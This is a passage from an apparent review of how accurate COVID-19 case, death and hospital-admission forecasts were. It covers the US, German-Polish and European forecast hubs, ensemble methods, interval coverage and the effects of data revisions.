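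Pretrained models need no local training, which could help in a new epidemic. However, Panja and colleagues found that their lead was less consistent on small datasets with many zeros, like those from an epidemic's first weeks. Only six of the 21 COVID-19 datasets end in 2020, and the shortest, 65 days of data from Spain, was too short for the 30-day test. How well such models would have done in March 2020 is still largely untested.

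### Why papers crowned different winners

The next table applies the criteria for a fair comparison to the main studies.

| Study | Forecast dates | Baseline | Vintage data | Settings chosen without the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perone | One | For the fit only | Unclear | Yes |
| Zavertyaev and colleagues | Many, over 21 months | Last day's count | Apparently not | Not fully |
| 2026 evaluation of global cases | Many, over six months | Three simple rules | Apparently not | Unclear |
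| McDonald and colleagues | Many, over half a year | Last value | Yes | Unclear |
| Béchade and colleagues | 14 per simulated epidemic | Seven-day mean | No revisions in the simulation | Not fully |
| Adiga and colleagues | Weekly in each outbreak | None | Apparently not | Yes, but with other places' data from the same weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Many, over several years | Last value | Apparently not | Yes, except for the best added features |
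| Panja and colleagues | Apparently one per dataset and horizon | Last value | Apparently not | Yes, mostly default settings |

Chance alone would produce different winners when studies use so few dates. If three models are equally good and four papers each test them on one independent date, the same model will win in all four with probability 1 in 27. Zhao and colleagues' comparison has the same problem because it used a single test week.

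Models with the same name can also differ greatly. Perone's automatic search chose an ARIMA model with $d=2$. The Omicron paper used $d=1$ with seven past values, and Béchade and colleagues used $d=0$, which tends to pull a forecast back towards the long-run average. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) fixes ARIMA(1,1,0) to keep the number of parameters small for short training windows. These choices can determine whether a forecast levels off or keeps rising, so one version's success is weak evidence about ARIMA in general.

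The stage of the epidemic also affects which model does best. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) points out that a model that does well in a stable period may react too slowly at a turning point, while a more responsive one may project noise forward. Testing on a quiet month will therefore tend to favour the slower model, and testing on a surge will tend to favour the more responsive one.

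Model rankings can depend on the score used. In Béchade and colleagues' simulations, a simple exponential curve had the second-best average rank of the 14 models at 7 days when only point forecasts were scored. By weighted interval score (WIS), it was among the worst because its intervals were sometimes far too wide. Point errors alone would have made it look like a good choice, even though its upper limits would have been of little use to a hospital planning for a bad week.

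## Case forecasts lodged before the outcome was known

Forecast hubs keep a public archive of forecasts that teams submitted before the outcome was known. They therefore provide the best evidence on how accurate short-term forecasts were in actual use, though they started too late to cover the first wave.

### From Monday's deadline to a score

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub ran on a weekly cycle. Teams uploaded their forecasts to GitHub, a public website for sharing code and data, where a program checked the format. The hub guaranteed that it would consider forecasts received by 3 p.m. Eastern time on Monday for that week's ensemble. Its staff built the ensemble by Tuesday morning, and CDC reviewed and published it on Thursday. The hub's *Weekly report* (2021) for mid-September reports that 48 models were submitted in one week.

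Each team predicted the number of cases that a place would report in each of the next four weeks. It gave seven quantiles of its forecast distribution: the median and the ends of three intervals (50%, 80% and 95%), so $K = 3$ in the WIS formula. The ensemble took the mean of the teams' values at each quantile until late July 2020, and the median from then on. For example, the upper end of its 95% interval became the median of all the teams' upper ends.

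After the week ended, evaluators compared all the forecasts with the same reported counts. A team couldn't adjust its model to the outcome or publish only the forecasts that turned out well, but it could skip weeks that looked hard. The US and European evaluations therefore compare each pair of models only on targets that both forecast. The German and Polish hub treated missing forecasts more harshly, giving each one the worst score that any other team received for that target.

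The US hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams didn't provide them. Of the 26 models in the main US evaluation of case forecasts, only three assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. The rest were closer to scenarios of what would happen if current conditions continued. The difference hardly matters for forecasts one week ahead, but a new lockdown or variant can make it large by four weeks.

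The hubs hold no forecasts from January to March 2020. The US hub began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and added cases in July. The German and Polish hub began in October 2020 and the European one in March 2021. By then forecasters had months of data, more testing and some practice, so the earliest forecasts were probably worse than those in the hubs. Nobody collected those early forecasts in a form that would allow the same evaluation.

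### Nearly ten million US forecasts

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made from the end of July 2020 to December 2021. They describe these as state-level forecasts in the abstract, but 9.4 million were for counties, 280,132 for states and territories, and 5,136 for the whole country. At each level, there were far fewer independent tests than forecasts, because the same few waves passed through most places at around the same time.

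Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level, and 11 did so at national level. One of them was the hub's own ensemble. These results don't match the abstract, which says that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline. The discussion section says that few teams did. The state-level result agrees with the earlier finding that about two-thirds of the models on CDC's list failed to beat a forecast of no change.

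The baseline repeats last week's count, so its median is wrong whenever cases rise or fall. Lopez and colleagues found that it still beat most teams in those periods because its intervals were wider. Many teams predicted the course of cases better than the baseline, but their intervals were far too narrow. Across all weeks and horizons, as few as 23% of outcomes fell inside the teams' 95% intervals. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical scale.

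LNQ-ens1 produced the best forecasts by most measures and was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every scale. It combined three machine-learning models, with weights its makers chose by hand each week after looking at the previous week's results. But they stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The relative WIS accounts for this by comparing models on shared targets, but the coverage figure doesn't, so LNQ-ens1 might have looked less well calibrated if its forecasts had continued.

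Relative to the baseline, forecasts were also less accurate for small counties than for large ones, and less accurate for states than for the whole country. Chance plays a bigger part in small counts. The hub's ensemble was an exception, with about the same relative WIS at every scale. Only the ensemble and LNQ-ens1 did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory.

Accuracy fell quickly as the forecast horizon grew. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included the leaders of the US hub, checked the ensemble's record up to September 2021 in *On the predictability of COVID-19*. At one week, its 95% intervals contained between 89% and 92% of outcomes, depending on the target. At three and four weeks, they contained less than 80% of case outcomes. The ensemble still had a lower average WIS than the baseline at all four horizons, but its advantage for cases shrank as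 the horizon grew.

Coverage fell below these averages in the weeks that mattered most. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the states' outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% interval, even one week ahead. Coverage dropped below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. An ensemble with 95% coverage in 60 weeks and 40% in the other 13 would still average 85%, which looks only slightly overconfident. Yet its interval would be nearly useless to a hospital or health office during the three months when it needed a warning.

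The last case forecasts that CDC published, in December 2021 as Omicron was spreading, were the worst. The ensemble's average weighted interval score (WIS) reached its highest level, and at every horizon, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places.

### Rising, peaking and falling

To compare stages of the epidemic, Lopez and colleagues classified each week in each state by its estimated reproduction number. They called a week "increasing" if the number was at least 90% likely to be above 1, and "decreasing" if it was at least 90% likely to be below 1. Weeks between a rise and a fall were peaks, and weeks between a fall and a rise were nadirs. They then estimated each model's WIS at the same average number of cases, because the WIS tends to be larger when counts are high.

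Most models did worst when cases were rising, when they generally predicted too few, and next worst when cases were falling, when they generally predicted too many. Scores were better at peaks and low points. Cases change less from week to week around a peak, so even a flat forecast does fairly well there, and the better scores don't mean that the models predicted the peaks.

Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as predicting an increase if it gave at least a 75% chance that cases would exceed the latest count. Such forecasts were most common for peak weeks, when the rise was about to end, and second most common for increasing weeks. Forecasts of a decrease were frequent for decreasing weeks, but also for nadirs. Most forecasts counted as predicting neither an increase nor a decrease. The errors at peaks and nadirs are what one would expect from models that pick up a trend only once it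 is visible and then extend it for too long.

A model's score at turning points alone would be a poor guide to its quality, because a model that predicted a sharp fall every week would score well at every peak but be wrong for months beforehand. Lopez and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting results for all four phases. However, they classify the phases using later estimates of the reproduction number. A forecaster at the time had to guess the phase, so the results do not directly provide a rule for choosing a model.

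### Germany and Poland in autumn 2020

The German and Polish hub added a further safeguard. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, deposited their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. The plan named the median ensemble as the main one, and fixed the baseline, the primary source of case counts and the rule for missing forecasts. This matters because an evaluator can also benefit from hindsight, for example by choosing a score on which a favoured model does well. (They added two more reference models later, and say so.)

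Thirteen teams took part over ten weeks, from 12 October to 19 December, while the second wave grew and both governments tightened restrictions. The evaluation concentrated on forecasts one and two weeks ahead. Because teams used data up to Monday and the target weeks ended on Saturday, these horizons were actually five and twelve days.

| Cases | Ensemble WIS | Baseline WIS | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% interval |
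|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany, 1 week | 8,094 | 12,998 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Germany, 2 weeks | 25,017 | 25,543 | 0.98 | 7 of 9 |
| Poland, 1 week | 8,862 | 18,119 | 0.49 | 9 of 10 |
| Poland, 2 weeks | 24,620 | 35,107 | 0.70 | 6 of 9 |

For Germany, the ensemble had a large advantage over the baseline at one week ahead but almost none at two. In forecasts made on 19 October, some models predicted a return to the lower numbers of previous weeks and others predicted exponential growth. Several had the upward trend right, but most models kept predicting a rise in early November, after a partial lockdown and new testing rules took effect and reported cases levelled off. Those errors were the main reason the ensemble's advantage shrank at two weeks. The baseline predicts a plateau every week, and Germany had one for about half the study, so some of the baseline's success was luck.

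In Poland, the ensemble also predicted too many cases just after the peak in mid-November. However, most models there adjusted within a week.

Human judgement did well in both countries. One entry, EpiExpert, averaged forecasts that experts and laypeople drew in a web application. It had a lower WIS than the ensemble for Germany at two weeks (22,157) and adapted quickly when growth slowed. People can account for a newly announced lockdown before it affects the counts. This explains at most part of the quick adaptation, because two formal models with no information about restrictions, Epi1Ger and EpiNow2, also adjusted quickly.

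Ten weeks in two neighbouring countries, with one turning point in each, is a small sample. The follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covers January to April 2021, when restrictions changed much less. Many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead in that period, but they still had trouble with the rebound in March, when the Alpha variant took over. The difference between the two periods suggests that how far ahead forecasts were useful depended heavily on how stable conditions were.

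### Thirty-two European countries

The European hub collected forecasts for 32 countries from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022, a period that included the Delta and Omicron waves. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models with the hub's ensemble. For cases, the ensemble's relative WIS in the typical country was 0.62 one week ahead and 0.90 four weeks ahead. Its 50% and 95% intervals contained about the right share of outcomes one week ahead but were increasingly too narrow at longer horizons.

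The individual models had a median relative WIS of 1.04 over cases and deaths together, so a typical model did slightly worse than the baseline. For cases, the ensemble did better than 83% of the individual models' scores, each for one model, country and horizon.

How the forecasts were combined made a large difference. The hub switched from the mean of the models to the median in late July 2021, because a few outlying forecasts had made the mean's intervals extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later recalculated both ensembles for the whole year. The table gives the average ratio of each ensemble's score to the baseline's.

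| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases, median of the models | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cases, mean of the models | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Deaths, median of the models | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Deaths, mean of the models | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.84 |

At four weeks, the mean ensemble for cases was worse than assuming no change, while the median ensemble was 22% better, a relative score of 0.78. The ensemble that the hub published scored worse than the median, at 0.90, partly because it used the mean for the first four and a half months. The two scores are also averaged over countries differently. The 0.78 also relies on hindsight, since the hub didn't know in March 2021 how badly outliers would affect the mean.

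### How an ensemble can win on average and still miss the turn

Over several forecasts, an ensemble can be more accurate than every model in it because the models make different mistakes in ordinary weeks. The ensemble might, for example, take the median of five models' forecasts of next week's cases.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Ensemble | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Week 1 | 900 | 980 | 1,040 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,040 | 1,020 |
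| Week 2 | 1,180 | 1,250 | 960 | 1,060 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,080 |
| Week 3 | 1,150 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,180 | 1,200 | 700 |
| Average error | 223 | 237 | 230 | 233 | 223 | 177 | |

In the first two weeks, some models are too high and others too low, so the ensemble median is close to the outcome. In week 3, cases drop suddenly, but all five models forecast further growth. The median lies within the range of the forecasts, so it is also too high, missing by 500. The ensemble still has the lowest average error because its errors in the other weeks are small enough to offset this one.

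The intervals have the same weakness. If the upper end of the 95% interval is below the outcome in more than half the models, it is also below the outcome in the median ensemble. Adding one model that correctly forecasts the turn doesn't help much. A sixth forecast of 720 in week 3 would lower the median only from 1,200 to 1,190. The median limits the effect of a single outlying forecast, even when that forecast is the only correct one.

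Giving more weight to models that had done well recently brought little benefit for case forecasts. The US hub's weighted ensemble did no better than the plain median in Lopez and colleagues' evaluation, and weighting by past scores didn't bring a systematic improvement in Germany and Poland. In Europe it made little difference to the median. The models that do well keep changing. Karlen-pypm, a US hub model that used data on circulating variants, predicted several upswings in cases fairly accurately, according to Reich and colleagues, but then often predicted far too many cases near the peak. An ensemble that gave it more weight after the upswings would have given it the most influence near the peak.

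### Why deaths were easier

Forecasts of deaths in the same US hub did much better than forecasts of cases. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) covers 28 models from April 2020 to October 2021. Of these, 18 beat the baseline, compared with seven of 22 for cases. The ensemble beat the baseline in every location, with a relative WIS of 0.61, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. The periods don't match exactly, since the deaths study ended before the Omicron wave, during which case forecasts were worst.

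Reich and colleagues estimated that, in forecasting deaths, the ensemble's improvement over the baseline rose from 33% one week ahead to 47% four weeks ahead, whereas its improvement for cases shrank at longer horizons.

The delay between a reported case and a reported death explains much of this. Suppose that 1% of reported cases end in death, and that these deaths are reported three weeks later. If weekly cases over the past four weeks were 7,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000, this week's deaths are 70, and those of the next three weeks will be 100, 150 and 200, even if transmission stops today. The baseline predicts 70 each time, so its error grows each week, while a model that uses case counts can be right at all three horizons. Case forecasters have no such early signal and must predict infections that haven't happened yet. Of the 28 death models, 24 used case data.

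Sherratt and colleagues add that the time from infection to death varies a lot between patients, so a sharp spike in infections produces a lower, longer rise in deaths. Death counts also had fewer reporting errors than case counts and fewer corrections afterwards. One infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing both stay stable over several rounds of infection.

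Case counts can also be a poor guide to future deaths. In November 2020, German cases levelled off and several models predicted that deaths would too. But cases were still rising among the oldest people, who were most likely to die, and most models considerably underestimated the rise in deaths in mid-December. Bracher and colleagues suggest that many models may have missed this rise because they ignored the age of the people infected.

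Death forecasts also lagged behind changes in trend. The US ensemble predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. Judgements of death forecasts also depend on the reference model. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2022) used formal statistical tests and found that no US team beat a simple time-series model one week ahead, though some did at three and four weeks. Death forecasts are also less useful to officials than equally accurate case forecasts, because deaths occur weeks after infection.

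### What the hubs show about model families

No type of model clearly performed best. Bracher and colleagues grouped the forecasts for Germany and Poland by method: agent-based models (which simulate individual people), SIR-type models, growth-rate models, human judgement and ensembles. Results varied widely within each group, and the only clear difference between groups was that growth-rate models were more likely to overshoot when a trend changed.

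Among the US death forecasts, models of the same type could differ widely in accuracy. Of the SEIR-type models, IHME's had a relative WIS of 0.79 and the University of California, Los Angeles's had 1.37. Carnegie Mellon's time-series model scored 0.78 and Georgia Tech's deep-learning model 0.75. A health official could therefore have learned little about whether to trust a model from knowing that it was SEIR-type. The case forecasts that beat the baseline at both state and national level also came from a mix of model types, including LNQ-ens1's three learning models, a growth-rate model from Los Alamos National Laboratory and an epidemic model from the University of Southern California that its makers fit by linear regression.

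Even a clear ranking wouldn't have isolated the effect of model type. Each entry combined an equation with a choice of data, a fitting method and a way of setting intervals, and teams could adjust the results by hand. Teams also changed their methods during the pandemic and described them only briefly. If a neural network with mobility data beats an SIR-type model without them, the gain may come from the network, the data or wider intervals. Lopez and colleagues couldn't determine why LNQ-ens1 did so well, and several other ensembles did worse.

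Extra data did not guarantee accuracy. Of the seven best individual models for forecasting US deaths, only four used information beyond case, hospital and death data.

The hubs can establish how accurate the whole forecasting process was, including the equation, the data and the people. Isolating the effect of one feature requires rerunning the same model with and without that feature on the same dates, and the hubs didn't collect such experiments. McDonald and colleagues' test of a simple autoregression against the hub's teams is more informative about design, although they ran it retrospectively.

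### Revised and anomalous counts

Forecasts submitted to a hub avoided the backtesting problem, but evaluators still had to decide which version of the outcome data to score them against and what to do when a county reported a month of old cases at once.

Lopez and colleagues scored forecasts against counts from Johns Hopkins University, dropping weeks with negative totals, such as one in Missouri in April 2021. They compared the counts as first reported with the April 2022 version and found that at least one day's count had changed in 721 of 4,241 weeks (17%). Their results were essentially the same when they removed those weeks.

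This is useful evidence that revisions to the outcomes don't explain the poor scores, but weaker evidence of how much revisions harmed the forecasts themselves. If a state first reports 5,000 cases for a week and later changes the figure to 8,000, dropping that week removes the forecasts of that week's cases but seems to keep the forecasts for the following weeks, which started from the incorrect 5,000.

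A second check, which removed unusual jumps and dips and the week after each, also changed little. Lopez and colleagues say that these outliers affected 686 of 27,489 combinations of week and location, or about 3%. But 27,489 is exactly 51 jurisdictions times 539 days, so it seems to be a count of days, not weeks. If the 686 are weeks, they make up about 17% of the combinations of week and location, and the check removed much more data than reported.

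The European evaluation by Sherratt and colleagues was stricter, excluding any forecast made in the week of a count that later changed by more than 5%, or in the week after. This makes the comparison between models fairer, since none of them could have accounted for the error. It also removes some of the hardest weeks for people using the forecasts, so the 0.62 and 0.90 may be better than the results they got.

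In Germany and Poland, the hub counted cases by the date on which the authorities reported them, so later revisions were rare, but backlogs remained a problem. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record. Two Polish teams allowed for this in their forecasts and the others did not. The ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts for Poland were off by about 14,200 cases on average, and missing a batch of 22,000 once in ten weeks could account for up to 15% of that error.

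A spike in the latest count distorts the baseline most, because the baseline carries the spike forward. Cramer and colleagues found that the baseline's largest errors for deaths tended to follow such spikes, while other models mostly avoided these errors. Some of the models' advantage could therefore come from being less sensitive to bad data, but probably only a small part, because one entry that did little more than remove outliers and project the latest level had a relative WIS of 1.00, matching the baseline.

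### The end of US case forecasts

The US hub cut the case forecasts from its official ensemble from four weeks ahead to two in early September 2021, and to one on 27 September. Reich and colleagues explain that the longer forecasts had failed repeatedly during large waves. Their informal rule was that a forecast was reliable enough to publish only if the coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. They admit choosing the rule after looking at the results. Almost any reasonable rule would have led to dropping the three- and four-week case forecasts, but the cut from two weeks to one is easier to dispute because ensembles elsewhere still beat the baseline at two weeks.

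CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because coverage had been low in successive surges. It kept publishing death forecasts, with a warning that CDC users should not rely on them for decisions about "the possibility or timing of rapid changes in trends".

The hub continued to accept case forecasts for research until the week of 20 February 2023. Its timeline doesn't give a reason for stopping, but other groups that stopped at about the same time cited a lack of data. Columbia University's *Shutting down our COVID-19 data visualization and mapping tools* (2023) says that its Shaman Lab, one of the hub's teams, ended its case projections because nobody was systematically collecting the data they required. The World Economic Forum's *The world’s leading COVID-19 tracker is closing down* (2023) reports that Johns Hopkins closed its tracker partly because less public health data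 was available. The hub had scored its case forecasts against the Johns Hopkins counts, so it was about to lose the data it needed to check their accuracy.

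## Hospital forecasts lodged before the outcome was known

CDC stopped publishing COVID-19 case forecasts in 2021 but still publishes forecasts of hospital admissions. It focuses on admissions because hospitals report them widely and the numbers are usually large enough to forecast, whereas deaths are rarer.

Hospital admission counts depend less on testing than case counts do. If a city doubles its tests, it finds more mild infections, but the number of people ill enough to need hospital care doesn't rise as a result. *Adherence and sustainability of interventions informing optimal control against the COVID-19 pandemic* uses French admissions for this reason. Testing still affects admission counts a little. England counted any patient with a positive test in the previous 14 days, including tests done in hospital, so the count could include someone admitted with a broken leg who also had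 a mild infection.

### How far ahead cases can warn of admissions

Admissions follow cases, so a forecaster can write the expected number of admissions on day $t$ as

$$A_t = a\sum_s d_s\,C_{t-s}$$

where $C_{t-s}$ is the number of cases reported $s$ days earlier, $a$ is the share of reported cases that end up in hospital, and $d_s$ is the share of those patients who enter hospital $s$ days after the report. This kind of sum is called a convolution.

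Reported cases give little warning of hospital admissions, because getting a test result takes up part of the roughly five days between first symptoms and admission. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* (Meakin, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) cites forecasting studies in which cases predicted admissions only four to seven days ahead.

Suppose the median delay from case report to hospital admission is seven days. About half of the people who will be admitted a week from now are already in the case count. Almost none of those who will be admitted two weeks from now are, so to forecast that far ahead, the forecaster has to predict cases first.

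The share $a$ also changes. If extra testing doubles reported cases while infections stay level, $a$ halves, and a model that keeps the old value will predict twice as many admissions as occur. A shift towards younger patients has a similar effect.

### Admissions, occupied beds and intensive care

Admissions count the people who enter hospital over a day or week, while occupancy counts everyone in a bed at one moment. Suppose a region admits 100 patients a day and each stays exactly ten days, so 1,000 beds are occupied. If admissions jump to 200 a day, occupancy is 1,100 after one day and 1,700 after a week. A forecast of no change would be 50% too low for admissions on the first day but only 9% too low for occupancy. A small percentage error is therefore weaker evidence of a good forecast for occupancy than for admissions, at least at short horizons.

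Forecasts of bed occupancy also depend on the length of stay. If the average stay rises from ten days to twelve, occupancy rises by a fifth even if admissions stay constant.

Forecasts of intensive care demand also depend on the uncertain share of patients who need it, and the smaller counts vary proportionally more by chance. A hospital that expects 100 admissions in a week will typically be off by about 10, or 10%, through chance alone. If one in ten of those patients needs intensive care, chance typically moves that number by about 3, or roughly 30%. The New York predictions that missed badly in spring 2020 were for beds, so they were subject to all of these problems.

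### English hospitals from October 2020 to April 2021

Meakin and colleagues forecast daily admissions at up to 129 NHS Trusts, typically groups of one to three hospitals. They made forecasts on 30 Sundays between 4 October 2020 and 25 April 2021, a period with two national lockdowns and the spread of the Alpha variant. They fitted each model separately to each Trust's last six weeks of data.

The first model averaged three time-series methods (ARIMA, exponential smoothing and no change) and used only past admissions. The second regressed admissions on local cases seven days earlier, with ARIMA errors. The third was the convolution described above. An ensemble took the mean of the three models' forecasts, and the baseline repeated the last day's admissions.

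England published cases by local authority and admissions by Trust, so the two models that used cases needed estimated case counts for each Trust. If 30% of a local authority's COVID-19 patients had gone to one Trust, that Trust was assigned 30% of the authority's cases. The shares were based on patients discharged by the end of September 2020 and stayed fixed through the winter.

| Model, 7 days ahead | WIS relative to the baseline | Trusts where it beat the baseline (of 129) |
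|---|---:|---:|
| Time series | 0.84 | 125 |
| Regression on earlier cases | 0.83 | 115 |
| Convolution | 0.79 | 118 |
| Ensemble of the three | 0.71 | 128 |

The convolution model performed best on average among the single models, but the time-series model beat the baseline in more Trusts. Using case data improved forecasts a lot in some Trusts and made them worse in others.

At 14 days the convolution's relative WIS rose to 1.09, so it was worse than assuming no change. The ensemble still scored 0.76, even though the convolution was one of its three members. But the ensemble's intervals were too narrow. The 90% intervals contained 76% of outcomes, and the 50% intervals contained 46%.

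The convolution model did especially badly on 3 and 10 January 2021. It used case forecasts that held the reproduction number constant, but England entered its third lockdown on 6 January and national admissions peaked on 12 January. Seven days ahead, only the ensemble beat the baseline on all 30 dates. At 14 days, every model did worse than the baseline on at least one date.

All the models beat the baseline by the most when admissions were falling fast, by up to 49% from mid-January. McDonald and colleagues found that models of US cases had a smaller advantage during declines. The delay between cases and admissions could explain part of the difference, because a fall in cases can help predict a fall in admissions. But the English time-series model also improved without case data, so following a long, steady decline must have helped too.

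To find out how much of the error came from the case forecasts, Meakin and colleagues reran the models with the observed case numbers instead. The convolution model's relative WIS at 14 days fell from 1.09 to 0.67, and the model beat the baseline in 125 Trusts, up from 81. The regression model's relative WIS for the forecast made on 13 December, as Alpha began to spread, fell from 1.33 to 0.99.

Yet perfect knowledge of future cases would have reduced the ensemble's WIS by only about 15%. Some of the remaining error was surely chance, since by late April the whole country had fewer than 100 admissions a day, under one per Trust. Meakin and colleagues conclude that better predictors or additional models would help more than better case forecasts.

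The reruns used case numbers known only afterwards, so they show only a best case. Meakin and colleagues describe the main forecasts as real-time, and their models produced an automated weekly report for UK policymakers. The seven-day lag in the regression may have benefited from hindsight, because they chose it by comparing forecast accuracy.

### France and earlier warning signs

If reported cases change only a week before hospitalisations do, a two-week forecast needs a predictor that changes earlier. Paireau and colleagues (2022) tried using such predictors in France to forecast up to 14 days ahead. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, describes how the team at the Institut Pasteur began with a single mechanistic model fitted to hospital data and switched to an ensemble for the second wave.

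The ensemble was the plain average of several statistical models, including ARIMA, regressions and two decision-tree methods. Its inputs included Google's data on people's movements, the share of positive tests, temperature and humidity. The team added predictors one at a time and kept the influential ones. Models with these early predictors did best, and the ensemble on average beat each of its members.

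Movement data can help because people's contacts change before infections do, and infections change before admissions. But movement is only loosely linked to infections, since a train journey with masks looks the same in the data as one without. Meakin and colleagues doubt that such predictors offer more than a limited benefit. The French evaluation was also a backtest, which is weaker evidence than forecasts the team had already issued and could not change.

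### California through Alpha, Delta and Omicron

California's health department launched a public website in June 2020 that collected forecasts from outside groups, and officials used it when deciding on measures such as reinstating a mask mandate during Omicron. White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, assessed the site's archived forecasts from February 2021 to February 2022. These forecasts were for the number of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients in each of 55 counties.

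These forecasts were made in real time, but White and colleagues later added the baseline, which is the average of the previous seven days. Their "14-day" error is the average over all days up to day 14, so it is an easier test than the one used in England, which assessed forecasts for day 14 alone.

Here, two single models had lower 14-day errors over the year than the ensemble, when each was compared with it on forecasts that both had made. They were COVID NearTerm, an autoregressive model from the University of California, San Francisco, and LEMMA, an SEIR model from Berkeley that used cases, admissions, occupied beds, deaths and antibody surveys. Columbia University's model came last, apparently behind the baseline.

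An autoregression and an SEIR model ranked highest and another epidemic model ranked lowest, which again gives little reason to prefer one family of models. The ensemble performed weakly because it took the median of very few models, and even fewer in rural counties, so there were fewer independent errors to cancel out.

COVID NearTerm made no forecasts for the rural north. On a score that also gave credit for making a forecast, the ensemble led in 22 of 55 counties during Omicron, and a simple model that extended the latest growth rate led in 20. A county health officer with no other forecast would reasonably prefer this score.

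During Omicron, most models usually forecast too low, though a few forecasts were far too high. Some groups also paused their forecasts to recalibrate for the new variant, which may have been honest but left officials with fewer forecasts just when they needed them.

White and colleagues suggest weighting models by their past accuracy in each county. Béchade and colleagues offer some support for this: in simulated epidemics, an ensemble that adapted to recent conditions reliably beat other methods. In the case hubs, however, weights based on past scores brought little benefit. White and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick the best model from local conditions, and it was right 66% of the time at 14 days. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because forecasts made on neighbouring days share most of their outcomes and the study seems to have included such forecasts in both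 the training and test data.

These scores cover only the median forecasts. White and colleagues couldn't compare the uncertainty ranges because the groups reported different percentiles (one gave every tenth percentile, another only the 5th, 50th and 95th). The scores therefore don't show whether a hospital that planned for the upper limit of a forecast would have had enough beds.

### The US hub and the search-data model

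The US hub also collected admissions forecasts, and a paper about a rival model reports some of its results for 2021. In *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) adapted ARGO, a flu model that adds Google searches to an autoregression. They forecast weekly admissions on each Monday of 2021 and compared ARGO with the hub's ensemble, the hub's baseline and AR7, an autoregression on the last seven days of admissions.

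| Mean absolute error (admissions a week) | US, 1 week | US, 2 weeks | Average state, 1 week | Average state, 2 weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARGO | 2,897 | 9,436 | 115 | 244 |
| AR7 | 4,726 | 10,957 | 134 | 276 |
| Hub ensemble | 6,302 | 10,856 | 162 | 265 |
| Last week's total repeated | 7,033 | 13,634 | 179 | 322 |
| Hub baseline | 7,168 | 13,183 | 193 | 320 |

Only the hub's two rows come from forecasts lodged in advance. In these, the ensemble beat the hub's baseline by 12% one week ahead and 18% two weeks ahead for the whole country, and by 16–17% for the average state. So, unlike the advantage for cases, this one didn't shrink in the second week. Cases already reported probably helped the forecasts, as they did for deaths.

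ARGO's lead over the ensemble is much less certain. Wang and colleagues describe a retrospective evaluation and don't mention using the data available on each Monday. Their formula also includes admissions on the forecast day, which nobody would have had in full that day. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, by contrast, combined forecasts submitted over the previous week, so some were already several days old.

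AR7's results suggest that this mattered. Although it is a very simple model, it beat the combined forecasts of the hub's teams by 25% nationally at one week, then fell slightly behind at two. Fresher data would produce this pattern, since a few extra days of counts help most at short horizons. Revisions could also have contributed. Bracher and Funk's reanalysis found that they were enough to explain most or all of the gain in Google's 2024/25 backtest. How much they contributed here is unclear, but rerunning ARGO on archived data would show this.

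Comparing ARGO with AR7 is fairer, because both had the same advantages and 56-day training window. ARGO's error for the average state was 14% lower than AR7's at one week and 12% lower at two. Wang and colleagues had also chosen their 11 search terms, such as "loss of taste", from data that ended before the test began. But ARGO also used cases, vaccination figures and admissions in neighbouring states, so its lower error can't be attributed to the searches alone.

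The table also leaves out the intervals and most of the Omicron wave, since the last forecast date was 27 December 2021. Lopez and colleagues found that coverage of the 95% intervals for cases fell below 50% as Omicron grew. That figure can't be assumed to hold for admissions, because forecasters of admissions could already see cases rising, though they had to guess how many of the people infected with a new variant would need hospital care. California's low medians suggest that they often guessed too low, but the number of outcomes that fell outside the intervals can't be worked out from point errors.

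### From a research hub to CDC

The original hub published its last evaluation of hospital forecasts in June 2023 and stopped accepting submissions on 1 May 2024. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* leaves out hospital data from 28 April to 1 November 2024, when reporting was not mandatory.

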